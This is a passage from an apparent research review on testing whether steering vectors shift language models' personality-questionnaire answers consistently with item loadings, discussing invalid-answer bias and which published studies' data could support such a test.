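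Comparing each persona only with itself would show that no answer had changed. But this comparison doesn't help if the model tends to give invalid answers when it would otherwise have given low ones. If invalid answers are more common on some items than others, the bias also differs between items and can look like an item-specific effect. Researchers should report the valid rate for each item in each condition, and lower α until nearly all answers are valid.

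Blas and colleagues forced the model to choose one of the permitted options on their questionnaire. This makes every answer valid but can hide the same problem. If the steered model puts only 2% of its probability on the five options, the recorded answer comes from that 2%, so the total probability of the options is worth recording too.

### Data for an item-level test

No published study seems to have compared the shifts a steering vector causes in item answers with the items' loadings, or fitted a MIMIC or measurement invariance model to steered answers. The five main steering studies here report trait totals, shares of choices or classification results, but several have materials that would make the test fairly easy to run.

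Frising and Balcells link to code and data, and their procedure produces 50 separate item answers for each of 406 characters. A researcher could estimate loadings from half the characters and build the vector from the other half, so that chance patterns in the same answers don't affect both. Measuring the shifts would require new runs, with each item asked separately and the characters present in both conditions.

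Blas and colleagues also provide code. Their questionnaire has 24 items per trait, and they built six vectors for each trait and model. Item answers for the self-statement and Yes/No vectors would allow a T1 test with 23 degrees of freedom. Adding a third vector built from different statements would make the test stronger, because the first two share their source texts.

The set-up of Liu and colleagues, who also provide code, would allow the most direct comparison of manipulations. With ten items per trait and four conditions (a control, a prompt, a vector and their hidden-text method), T1 would have 18 degrees of freedom. A pass could still reflect shared vocabulary, because all three methods start from descriptions of the same trait. The experiment also has no background personas, so a researcher would have to add some to estimate the loadings and the sampling error.

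Hsu and colleagues' study has varied respondents, unlike Liu and colleagues'. Adding one of Hsu and colleagues' trait directions while the model answers would produce the missing shifts in its answers, and the differences between the students' profiles would let researchers estimate the control loadings.
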